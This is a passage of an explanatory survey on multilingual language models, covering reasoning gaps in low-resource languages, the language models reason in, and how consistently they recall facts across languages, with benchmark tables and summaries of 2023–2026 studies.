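| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
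| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash got 2 of the 250 problems wrong in English and an average of 9 wrong in the low-resource languages. It did almost as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource group, so a shortage of training text can hardly explain why it did slightly worse than in English. Mistranslations and scoring errors like those in older versions of MGSM might explain the difference, because they can affect Indonesian as easily as Lao.

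The weaker open models' scores fell much further. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 57 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, although its English score was only 6 points below Gemini's. Gemma-3-27B scored 68.8% in Ilocano. SEA-LION, a model the same size as Gemma whose developers optimised it for Southeast Asian languages, averaged 83.8% in the low-resource group, almost the same as Gemma's average.

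Gemini lost 6.2 points on the reading test, more than twice its loss in mathematics. The scores are not comparable, so this does not show that the model has more trouble understanding text than reasoning about it. The reading test measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one, so a correct paraphrase loses points. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 73.8 in English because it often paraphrased instead of copying. Models also lost points in languages such as Burmese and Khmer because they frequently wrote Western digits where the passage had local numerals.

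The mathematics test can miss misreadings, because a model may misunderstand the story and still combine the numbers correctly. Sometimes the misreading is visible in the solution. In the Ilocano problems "lawas" means "week", but in neighbouring Cebuano it means "body", and in several failed solutions the models started writing about health.

### Understanding the question or working out the answer

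A more direct way to separate understanding from reasoning is to give the model the meaning of the question and see how much of the gap between languages remains. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* with Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons mostly in English whatever the language of the question. They left the question in Swahili, inserted a correct English translation at the start of the reasoning trace, and had the model continue from there.

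On the easiest of three levels tested from PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test, translation raised accuracy in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0%, against about 95% in English. On the hardest of the three, it raised accuracy from 28.8% to 50.4%, against 55% in English. Translation therefore removed most of the gap at both levels, although the harder problems require far more reasoning. Writing up the result in Swahili had little effect on accuracy, since scores changed little when the answer was taken from the reasoning trace instead of the reply. Across five models and ten languages, the quality of a model's translations from a language into English also correlated very strongly (0.95) with its accuracy on problems in that language.

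Translating every question first doesn't always help. In *PluraMath* (2026), which tests mathematics in underrepresented languages, machine translation into a high-resource language helped one open model marginally and the others not at all. A machine translation may contain the same misunderstanding it is meant to prevent, whereas the translations that Kang and colleagues inserted were supplied with the test. In a more practical setting, they translated only the questions that a detector flagged as misunderstood, a fifth of the total, and average accuracy over ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0%.

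Enevoldsen and colleagues argue that reading the problem is only part of the difficulty. Their templates record each calculation, so a program can check a solution first for the numbers from the problem, then for the intermediate results and then for the answer. They compared languages by the number of pages in Common Crawl and found that the disadvantage of low-resource languages grows as the solution proceeds. A language with one standard deviation more pages had 1.4 times the odds of success at the first check, 1.6 times at the second and 2.2 times at the third.

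The result could still reflect a failure of understanding, because the first check only tests whether the model copied the numbers. A model that takes "5 less" to mean "5 times less" copies the same 5 and goes wrong at the next calculation. Part of the growth comes from formatting, because the models had to put the final number in a marked box and did so in 94.5% of German solutions but only 77.1% of Marathi ones.

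Models also have difficulty using reasoning written in a low-resource language. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave reasoning traces in Swahili and Telugu to a model that was answering in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when they first translated the traces into English. A model that reasons in Swahili has to read its own Swahili at every step, so its weakness in the language can cause errors well after it has read the question.

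Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested how well results in some languages predict results in another. The features of a language, mainly its amount of web text and its grammatical distance from English, explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the differences specific to a particular model in a particular language. Predictions of a model's score in a language left out of the analysis were typically off by 6 points. Testing the model on ten problem templates in that language reduced the error to about 4 points.

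### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

Models often fail to reason in the language they are asked to use. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on questions in 11 languages, including problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The largest DeepSeek model tested reasoned in the requested language in only 46% of cases. When asked to reason in the same language as the problem, it nearly always did so for German and Russian. For French problems, however, it wrote 97% of its reasoning traces in English, and for Japanese problems it wrote 80% in Chinese. English and Chinese were the two main languages of its training data.

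The researchers then started the trace themselves with a sentence, in the requested language, saying that the model would think in that language. The model continued in that language 98% of the time, but its accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 26% to 17%. Its accuracy on the easy MGSM problems did not fall (70.2% before, 71.7% after). Reasoning in the user's language thus seems to reduce accuracy mainly on hard problems. The reduction may also be smaller for stronger models. In the *DEEPSEA* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost equally accurate on MGSM whether it reasoned in English or in the language of the problem.

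Users may want a model to reason in their own language so that they can read the working, even if its answers are somewhat less accurate. A pupil needs to follow the steps, and a doctor may want to see which symptom the model overlooked. Only people who read English can check an English trace. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes a Greek reasoning model, goes further and treats the trace itself as the product. It considers an English trace that a Greek user can't read to be a defect, even when the answer is right.

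A model that reasons in English can also lose details of the original text. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports on a model that answered questions from German documents. In one English trace, the model dropped the umlaut from the name of a river, the Südask, but it kept the umlaut when reasoning in German. Forcing the model to reason in a particular language hurt performance less when that language matched the documents, but forced German reasoning still did no better than the English reasoning the model chose by itself.

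### What training can recover

A model forced to reason in a particular language may have rarely done so before, and training it to do so reduces the loss of accuracy. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on reasoning puzzles in 11 languages. The models earned a reward for each correct answer and an extra one if the reasoning trace was in a chosen language, either English or the language of the question. After 500 rounds of training, reasoning in English was only 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate on average than reasoning in the language of the question, depending on the model.

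The advantage of reasoning in English was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German. Dobler and colleagues skipped any language that a model used in fewer than 2.5% of its initial traces, because training can reward a model for reasoning in a language only if the model sometimes does so already. Their averages therefore leave out the hardest cases. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, got a similar result by training on Japanese examples. Its model wrote all its traces in Japanese and did about as well as English-reasoning models on most tests, but worse on several.

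Mofakhami and colleagues compared their small model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, with three others across four tiers of languages, which they ranked by number of Common Crawl pages. The top tier includes English, Czech and Vietnamese, and the bottom one Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. The share of traces in the user's language (%) was:

| Model | How it came to use the user's language | Top tier | Bottom tier |
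|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya L2-Thinker (3.35 billion parameters) | Training on traces in 45 languages | 99 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | A supplied opening phrase | 93.3 | 87.2 |
| M-Thinker-7B | Training on traces in 5 languages | 99.6 | 71.6 |
| Magistral-Small-24B | Training on traces in a few languages | 72 | 5 |

The opening phrase kept Qwen3.5-4B in the user's language but did not keep it accurate. In the top tier it scored 61.5% and Tiny Aya 58.8%, but in the bottom tier it was more than 25% behind Tiny Aya. Between the top and bottom tiers, M-Thinker's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 23.5% and its traces grew from 3,200 to 6,600 tokens. Tiny Aya used fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. The extra length was often a sign of failure, as longer traces contained more repetition and some of Qwen's were stuck in a loop. The tiers do not answer identical sets of questions, because each language counts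 only in the tests that include it. Those tests also cover common sense and writing.

The researchers trained a second version of Tiny Aya on the same problems with all the traces in English. Comparing the two versions gives a fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost by reasoning in the user's language. On five of six tests, the version that reasoned in the user's language scored at most 2 or 3 points lower. On PolyMath's more advanced problems, it scored 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for the version that reasoned in English, so it gave two fifths fewer correct answers.

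Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *AdaMame*, tried to avoid this loss by gradually increasing the reward for reasoning in the user's language. The model first learns from 30,000 reasoning traces in five languages, then trains by solving problems for rewards. A wrong answer earns nothing in any language. A correct answer earns 1 if the trace is in a different language from the question. If the languages match, it earns 1.2 at the start of this training and 3 by the end. The model can therefore explore at first in whichever language works best, before the growing reward favours the user's language more strongly.

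After reward training with a growing language bonus, a model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 67.9% of corrected MGSM problems at least once in four tries, up from 50.8%. Its score for keeping to the user's language, which also penalises mixing languages within a trace, rose from 57.5 to 70.1, and its traces shrank to about a tenth of their length. Reward training without the bonus reached 66.6% and 67.8, so the bonus added 1.3 points of accuracy and 2.3 of language fidelity. These gains may be due to chance. Three training runs of the Greek model with the same configuration but different random seeds differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy.

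Larger models can recover more of the accuracy lost by reasoning in a requested language on competition problems. Lim, Tjhi and Chieu (2026), in *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages*, tested a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on AIME problems in Chinese, English and Indonesian. It solved 82% at least once in five tries, but only 50% when the working also had to be in the requested language. After they trained it on its own traces, which another model had translated and checked, the second figure rose to 79% and the first fell to 80%. The average accuracy of a single try, regardless of the language of the working, fell from 70% to 64%. English and Chinese make up two thirds of this comparison, so it is weak evidence about languages with little text.

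### Cutting the reasoning short

A readable reasoning trace is most useful for checking an answer if the model needed the written reasoning to reach it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need it. They had three DeepSeek models solve MGSM problems in 11 languages, writing each trace in the language of the question. They then cut each trace after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its sentences and made the model give a numerical answer immediately. If the model answers correctly from a short piece of the trace, this suggests that it had worked out the answer internally before writing it down.

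With no working, the largest model answered about one problem in five correctly on the first try in English, French and Chinese. Averaged over all the cuts to the working, its accuracy was 75% in English and 38% in Swahili, compared with 52% and 10% for the smallest model. Some of these answers were already visible in the remaining text, so the researchers also calculated a score that discounts them. It was 53% in English and 30% in Swahili for the largest model, and 38% and 8% for the smallest.

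Dividing the discounted score by the full one gives the share of correct answers that came before the number appeared in the trace. For the largest model this is 71% in English (53/75) and 79% in Swahili (30/38). Its discounted score is lower in Swahili because it solves fewer problems even with the complete trace, so the gap doesn't mean that it works differently there. An early answer also doesn't mean that the working was unnecessary, since a trace cut at 80% may lack only the last addition.

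Memorisation explains part of the result. Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning, changed one number in each and asked again. The largest model gave the old answer at least once in ten tries on 32% of the changed problems in English and 37% in Swahili. For the smallest model, the figures were 31% and 52%. About a tenth of the changes left the old answer correct, so these rates somewhat overstate memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the largest model still solved more than 80% of them in both languages, and recall of the wording alone would not explain that.

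Another model, Nemotron-32B, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it, so much of such a trace doesn't show how the model found the answer. On AIME problems, early answers were very rare in every language. The largest DeepSeek model's discounted score was 6% in English and zero in Swahili. The working matters most on hard problems like these, where making a model reason in the user's language also reduces accuracy the most.

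## The same factual question asked in several languages

A model can often work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to recall a fact such as the year an organisation was founded. If it recalls the year correctly in Hindi but incorrectly in Hebrew, people who ask in those two languages get different answers, and they cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

### From simple agreement to RankC

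The simplest measure of consistency between languages is the share of questions that a model answers the same way in each language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh to 97.9% of questions about political votes, while a Mistral model did so for only 50.0%. When there are few possible answers, some of this agreement is due to chance. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random in each of the four languages would still give four matching answers to one question in eight.

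Other measures count only correct answers, so a model gets no credit for giving the same wrong answer in two languages. One divides the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and reports the share it still judges correctly after translation.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a score called RankC, which ignores correctness and compares whole rankings of answers. The model gets an unfinished sentence, such as "Steve Jobs worked for", and about ten candidate endings, including Apple, Google, Nintendo and Microsoft. It assigns each candidate a probability, and sorting these gives a ranking in each language. For every position *j*, P@*j* is the share of the top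 *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. With *N* candidates, the score for one question is a weighted average:

score = *w*₁ × P@1 + *w*₂ × P@2 + … + *w*ₙ × P@*N*

where *w*ⱼ = e^(*N* − *j*) / (e^(*N* − 1) + e^(*N* − 2) + … + e^0)

Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking matters most. RankC is the mean score over all questions. Here is the calculation for four candidates and two invented rankings:

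| *j* | Weight | Top *j* in English | Top *j* in Hungarian | P@*j* | Weight × P@*j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | Apple | Apple | 1 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.237 | Apple, Microsoft | Apple, Nintendo | 1/2 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.087 | Apple, Microsoft, Google | Apple, Nintendo, Microsoft | 2/3 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.032 | all four | all four | 1 | 0.032 |

The score is 0.85. If the Hungarian ranking instead matched the English one except that Microsoft and Apple were swapped, the score would drop to 0.36, because the top-ranked answers in the two languages would differ.

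RankC measures how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers to the same question in two languages. With ten candidates, first place carries 63% of the weight and two random rankings score about 16% on average. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 25% in early results on 6,792 questions in 17 languages, which looks poor against that baseline. Its accuracy was 26%, compared with 21% for a version about a fifth of its size, but its RankC was only 2 points higher.

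A high RankC score seems to indicate knowledge that two languages share. The researchers altered BLOOM's parameters so that it favoured "Microsoft" as the English ending to the sentence about Steve Jobs. BLOOM then also favoured the false answer in Spanish and Vietnamese, which had RankC scores of about 50% with English, but not in Hungarian or Greek, which scored about 25%. The researchers saw the same pattern with all six facts they tried.

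*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses a standard rank correlation instead of RankC's weights. Both methods need a ranked list of candidate answers, but the companies behind the leading models generally don't reveal the probabilities needed to rank them. Studies of newer models therefore tend to compare written answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) mainly tests a way of correcting inconsistency. To measure inconsistency, it collects ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, converts them into English and compares how often each answer occurs in each language.

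### What two accuracy scores leave open

How far a model's errors in two languages overlap also determines what a user could gain by asking in both. With 90% accuracy in one language and 80% in the other, the extremes are:

| | Right in both | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overlap completely | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Errors never overlap | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

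The share of questions the model answers correctly in exactly one language can therefore range from 10% to 30%. At 10%, someone who speaks both languages gains nothing by asking again in the model's weaker language. At 30%, asking again gives the right answer to every question the model first got wrong, though the person would still have to recognise it.

The range becomes much wider when accuracy is lower, as it is on quiz questions. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, took 3,300 multiple-choice questions from an online quiz site and put them to 30 open models in six European languages. A selection of the scores (accuracy in %, where guessing earns 25):

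| | English | French | Italian | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 63 | 67 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63 | 66 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 53 | 49 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| LLäMmlein-7B | 43 | 39 | 36 | 46 | 36 | 37 |
| Minerva-7B | 45 | 38 | 44 | 34 | 37 | 34 |
| Average of all 30 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 45 |

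All six are high-resource languages, yet the average model lost 4 to 6 points outside English and French. Models may have done so well in French because much of the quiz material is French. The same site supplied another 5,340 questions that the researchers used only in French. LLäMmlein, trained for German, and Minerva, trained for Italian, each did much better in its target language than in the other non-English ones.

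Apertus-70B scored 63% in English and 62% in Spanish, but similar scores don't mean it answered the same questions correctly in both languages. Given only those two scores, the share of questions it answered correctly in just one language could be anywhere from 1% to 75%. Mosolova and Seddah checked the answers separately and found that some models do answer the same question differently in different languages.

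Accuracy also depended on the subject of the question. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly answered one about what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant. The absolute scores probably understate what these models could do in a chat, because the researchers judged answers by the probability of each option, as in *MuBench*, and their main tests didn't use the chat format that many of the models were trained on.

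### Facts about a country in its own language

Models recall facts about a country best in that country's language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) tested this with X-FaKT, a set of roughly 800 questions about 13 countries, each asked in 13 languages. The questions ask which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician is from. Several models correctly said in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia but got it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili.

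The researchers compared error rates for questions in the language of the country concerned, such as questions about Nepal in Nepali, with error rates for the same kind of question in the other languages. Five of the 14 models (errors in %):

| | In the country's own language | In other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 25.8 |
| Phi-4-14B | 12.9 | 30.2 |
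| DeepSeek-7B | 31.5 | 63.7 |

Llama-3-8B made more than five times as many errors when the question was in a language from elsewhere. The larger Llama made far fewer errors of both kinds, but its error rate was still four times as high when the language was from elsewhere.

Part of this difference has a simpler explanation. Every question about India has the answer "India", so a model that leans towards India whenever it reads Hindi will do well on those questions without knowing anything about the people or places in them. Aggarwal and colleagues saw signs of this lean in another test, where models had to identify a person's country from a short text and were swayed by where the person's name is common. The error rates in the table can't distinguish knowledge of a country from a tendency to name it.

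X-FaKT's measure of how well knowledge carries over depends only on the difference between the average error rates in the two settings, so a model that fails on 20% of questions in both gets a perfect score even if it fails on different facts in each. X-FaKT combines this measure with accuracy to avoid rewarding models that are equally bad everywhere, but the combined score still doesn't compare individual answers.

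### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a test from Google, covers facts that are likely to appear in a model's training data in only one language. The facts come from Wikipedia articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and existed in only one of 12 languages. One is the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. People discarded unsuitable questions, added context where a foreign reader would need it, and checked the translations. The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

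ECLeKTic has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the language tested. The transfer score considers only questions that the model gets right in the source language and reports how often it also gets them right in another. Results from early 2025, in %:

| | Overall success | Transfer score |
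|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 |

Dividing the first score by the second gives accuracy in the language of the article, which was 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model could also answer about two thirds of the questions it got right in that language when asked in another one.

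The result depended heavily on the pair of languages. Gemini correctly answered in Indonesian every question it got right in German, but it correctly answered in Japanese only 23.5% of those it got right in Portuguese. The direction of transfer also mattered. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time, while facts from articles in other languages transferred to Hindi 59.6% of the time.

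The method assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means the fact is rare in that language. This is only roughly true, since a model's training data may include an English film forum that mentions Tobias Meister. Models can also transfer some facts to languages in which they haven't seen them. In later tests, models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although researchers found the name online only in Hindi, English and Korean.

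Hints improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results. Its overall success rate was 34.5% without help, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language and 47.4% when it gave the article's title. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt included the article itself in the original language. The model could evidently understand the questions and read the source, so most of its failures came from not recalling the facts.

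### Newer models on the same questions

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran ECLeKTic on 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and argue that the transfer score is misleading. For example, a model that answers each question correctly half the time in every language would have a transfer score of 50%, even though its accuracy doesn't depend on language. Of the questions it answered correctly in the source language, it would get half wrong when asked in another language, just as it would if asked again in the same one.

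They therefore asked a model each question ten times in every language. For each question they compared the share of correct answers in the source language with the share in the other languages, then drew the best-fitting straight line through zero. The slope of that line is their score. The imaginary model above would have a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.8, a model that always answers a question correctly in the source language answers it correctly about eight times in ten in the other languages.

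A larger model can get a higher transfer score without doing better on the new score, the slope. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger version was more accurate in the languages without an article (25.4% against 18.0%) and had a higher transfer score (61% against 53.5%), but both versions had a slope of about 0.82. This means the larger version had learned more facts but transferred about the same share of them between languages.

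Gemini 3 Flash had the best slope of all the models, averaging 0.89 over ECLeKTic, the corrected MGSM mathematics problems and a short version of the MMLU-ProX exam. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.77. The margins of error are wide, so small differences in rank mean little.

Newer models had a higher median slope than older ones in mathematics (0.97 versus 0.90) and on the exam (0.93 versus 0.75), but Bajpai and colleagues found no such improvement on ECLeKTic. Script also mattered only on ECLeKTic, where the average slope was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different ones. On the other two tests, the difference was within 2 points. High scores on translated exams are therefore weak evidence that a model can recall local facts in another language. Bajpai and colleagues add that people can now look up such facts with a search tool, which makes the weakness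 less serious in practice.

### Rejecting false statements

A model that picks the right answer from a list may still accept a false claim from a user. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in eight languages with 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database. They made false versions of each fact by replacing its subject or object. For instance, replacing "Warsaw" in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" with another city could make a plausible falsehood, while replacing it with a random entry could make an absurd one. The model had to say whether each sentence was true.

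The table shows how often four models accepted the true sentences and rejected those with a plausible false object (in %):

| | True: English | True: German | True: Korean | False: English | False: German | False: Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 76.4 | 58.0 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 79.2 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 50.0 | 40.1 | 88.2 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
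| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.4 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 89.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B labels nearly every sentence true in Korean, so it scores higher in Korean than in English on true sentences but 47 points lower on false ones. Park and colleagues emphasise a different gap on false sentences, the 28 points by which Korean trails German. The average of the model's scores on true and false sentences is 59% in Korean, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and 78% in English.

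Qwen3-8B errs in the opposite direction. In Korean it accepted only 40% of the true sentences, though it rejected false ones about as well as it did in English. Llama would rank far ahead of Qwen in Korean on a test of only true sentences and far behind on a test of only false ones, so either test alone would mislead a Korean user.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected false sentences equally well in all three languages, but it had an advantage because it also wrote them. Nobody checked the sentences by hand, so awkward Korean may have contributed to the other models' errors. Most models were also better at rejecting plausible falsehoods than absurd ones, doing at least as well on the plausible ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. Park and colleagues suspect that the models judge by how familiar a sentence looks and respond erratically to odd ones.

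### Whether accuracy explains consistency

Consistency between languages may be only a by-product of accuracy, since a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. If so, developers could ignore consistency and work only on accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check this.

Researchers compared ways of questioning a model. In the usual method, the model answers directly in the user's language. In another, it works on the question separately in each of 13 languages and takes the most common answer. The second method was both more accurate and more consistent, and the researchers wanted to know whether the gain in accuracy explained all of the gain in consistency.

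For every question and pair of languages, they recorded whether both answers were right, one was right or neither was, and whether the two answers agreed. They then calculated how consistent the new method would be if it only moved pairs from one group to another, while the rate of agreement inside each group stayed the same. With invented figures:

| | Both right | One right | Neither right | Consistent overall |
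|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary way: share of pairs | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
| Ordinary way: agreement in the group | 100% | 0% | 30% | 49% |
| New way: share of pairs | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| New way: expected from accuracy alone | 100% | 0% | 30% | 66% |

If the answers obtained the new way agreed in 72% of pairs, accuracy would explain 17 points of the improvement and leave 6 unexplained. In the real experiment, the 13-language method was also 6 points more consistent than its accuracy predicted. Letting the model choose one language to think in gave an unexplained gain of 4.3 points. Both figures are very unlikely to be due to chance.

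Consistency is therefore partly independent of accuracy, but the gain in consistency that accuracy doesn't explain is less valuable than it sounds. Two right answers to a factual question agree almost by definition, and a right answer disagrees with a wrong one. Apart from mistakes by the judge model, the unexplained gain must therefore come from the model giving the same wrong answer in more languages, as we would expect when answers in every language draw on the same 13 lines of reasoning. How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer depends on how often errors coincide like this.

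The experiment compares ways of questioning the same models, so it doesn't directly show what happens when one model is more accurate than another. The results for BLOOM and GPT-OSS do. In both families, the larger model was more accurate but didn't share much more of its knowledge between languages. Training can also affect accuracy and consistency differently. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) found that the method that raised accuracy most was not the one that raised consistency most. Only very high accuracy forces answers to agree across languages, and even strong models score far below that level on ECLeKTic.

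### How much is random variation

Some apparent language effects may be the ordinary variation between repeated answers in one language, and *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that most are. The paper's example, taken from a Hindi article, is the question of when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi, and its answers in other languages were scattered around that year. If the model could access the fact only in Hindi, those other answers should have been wild guesses from any century.

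To test more widely whether random variation explains the differences between languages, researchers asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times. They expected that combining the ten answers should cancel out random errors and bring the languages closer together, but would make the disagreement clearer if a model consistently preferred a different answer in another language. The differences shrank steadily as they combined more answers. They estimated that random variation accounts for the difference on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of questions in a mixed-language version of MMLU. The other 5 to 10% may reflect real barriers between languages or faults in the tests.

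Turning off a model's deliberate randomness does not have the same effect. With it off, Gemini answered 1986 every time to the question about Kreeda Bharti, whereas its varied answers averaged 1991.7.

The finding is compatible with large differences in accuracy between languages. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 90% of tries in English and 60% in Hebrew, and that its wrong answers are all different. The most common of ten answers will almost always be right in both languages, so this method would show no barrier. But one English answer and one Hebrew answer agree only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), compared with 81% for two English answers (0.9 × 0.9) and 36% for two Hebrew ones (0.6 × 0.6). The model has the fact in both languages but gives it much less reliably in Hebrew. A user who asks once gets a wrong answer four times as often in Hebrew as in English.

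The 90% estimate for ECLeKTic may also be too high. To compare free-text answers, Piratla and colleagues turned them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averaged these across all eleven other languages. If a model were consistently wrong in Korean alone, the average would change only slightly. However, they saw the same trend when they analyzed high- and low-resource languages separately.

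Results from Diskind and colleagues suggest that, even after repeated tries, models miss more facts in some languages than in others. Their questions covered facts that appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. Thirteen tries in Japanese produced the right answer at least once for 68.5% of the Japanese questions, compared with 86.2% for one try in each of 13 languages on the same questions. In English, the switch raised the figure only from 84.0% to 87.2%. The larger gain in Japanese suggests that random variation between tries doesn't fully explain the misses, because more tries in Japanese would then have worked nearly as well as tries in other languages.

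Two studies of other tasks also find a language effect beyond the ordinary variation between repeated runs. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model answered mathematics problems 32 times in each language. Its answers agreed more within a language than between languages, even after training designed to make them agree. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared the steps models take when completing tasks with tools such as search or translation. They ran every task twice in each language to measure agreement within and between languages in the same way.

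With deliberate randomness switched off, the average similarity between two runs was 0.84 in the same language and 0.61 in different languages. With some randomness, the first figure fell to 0.70 and the second hardly changed, at 0.60. Randomness hid some of the effect of language because it made the models less consistent even within one language. Four large open models kept 71 to 73% of their own consistency when the language changed. That percentage seems too high, because even unrelated sequences of steps have a similarity above one half, and correcting for this lowers it about fivefold. The study measured the similarity of procedures, and a model can reach the same fact through different steps.

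In factual recall, much of the disagreement between languages probably comes from the model being less certain in the weaker language. A smaller part, which varies by language, probably comes from facts the model can hardly recall in that language. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps with the first problem. Piratla and colleagues also tried adding five translations of the question to a single prompt, which raised GPT-5's overall success on ECLeKTic from 50.9% to 54.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7% to 35.7%. Those translations came with the test, so an ordinary user would have to supply them.

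### When sources in two languages disagree

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so they don't need to recall the fact, but searching can introduce a new inconsistency. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked about facts from after each model's training data ended and kept only the questions the model got wrong without the articles, so that it had to rely on what it read.

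In one version of the test, the models were given an English article that lacked the fact and an article in another language that contained it. The proprietary models found the fact about equally often whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three small open models scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

In the other version, the researchers inserted a conflicting name, number, date or place into the English article. The models' answers strongly followed the article in the language of the question. For example, someone asking in Korean would tend to get the date from the Korean article, and someone asking in English would tend to get the date from the English one. The models had both articles and could have pointed out the conflict. Additional training reduced this preference by up to 61.5%.

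## Why a fact is available in one language and missing in another

If a model names the capital of Canada correctly in English but not in Chinese, the fact must be somewhere in its parameters. The model may fail to retrieve the fact when asked in Chinese, or it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Chinese. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so researchers study what happens inside the model. This requires access to its parameters, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The findings may not hold for the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

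### One question, layer by layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers called the token's internal representation, and each layer adjusts these numbers using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, an output step turns the final token's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

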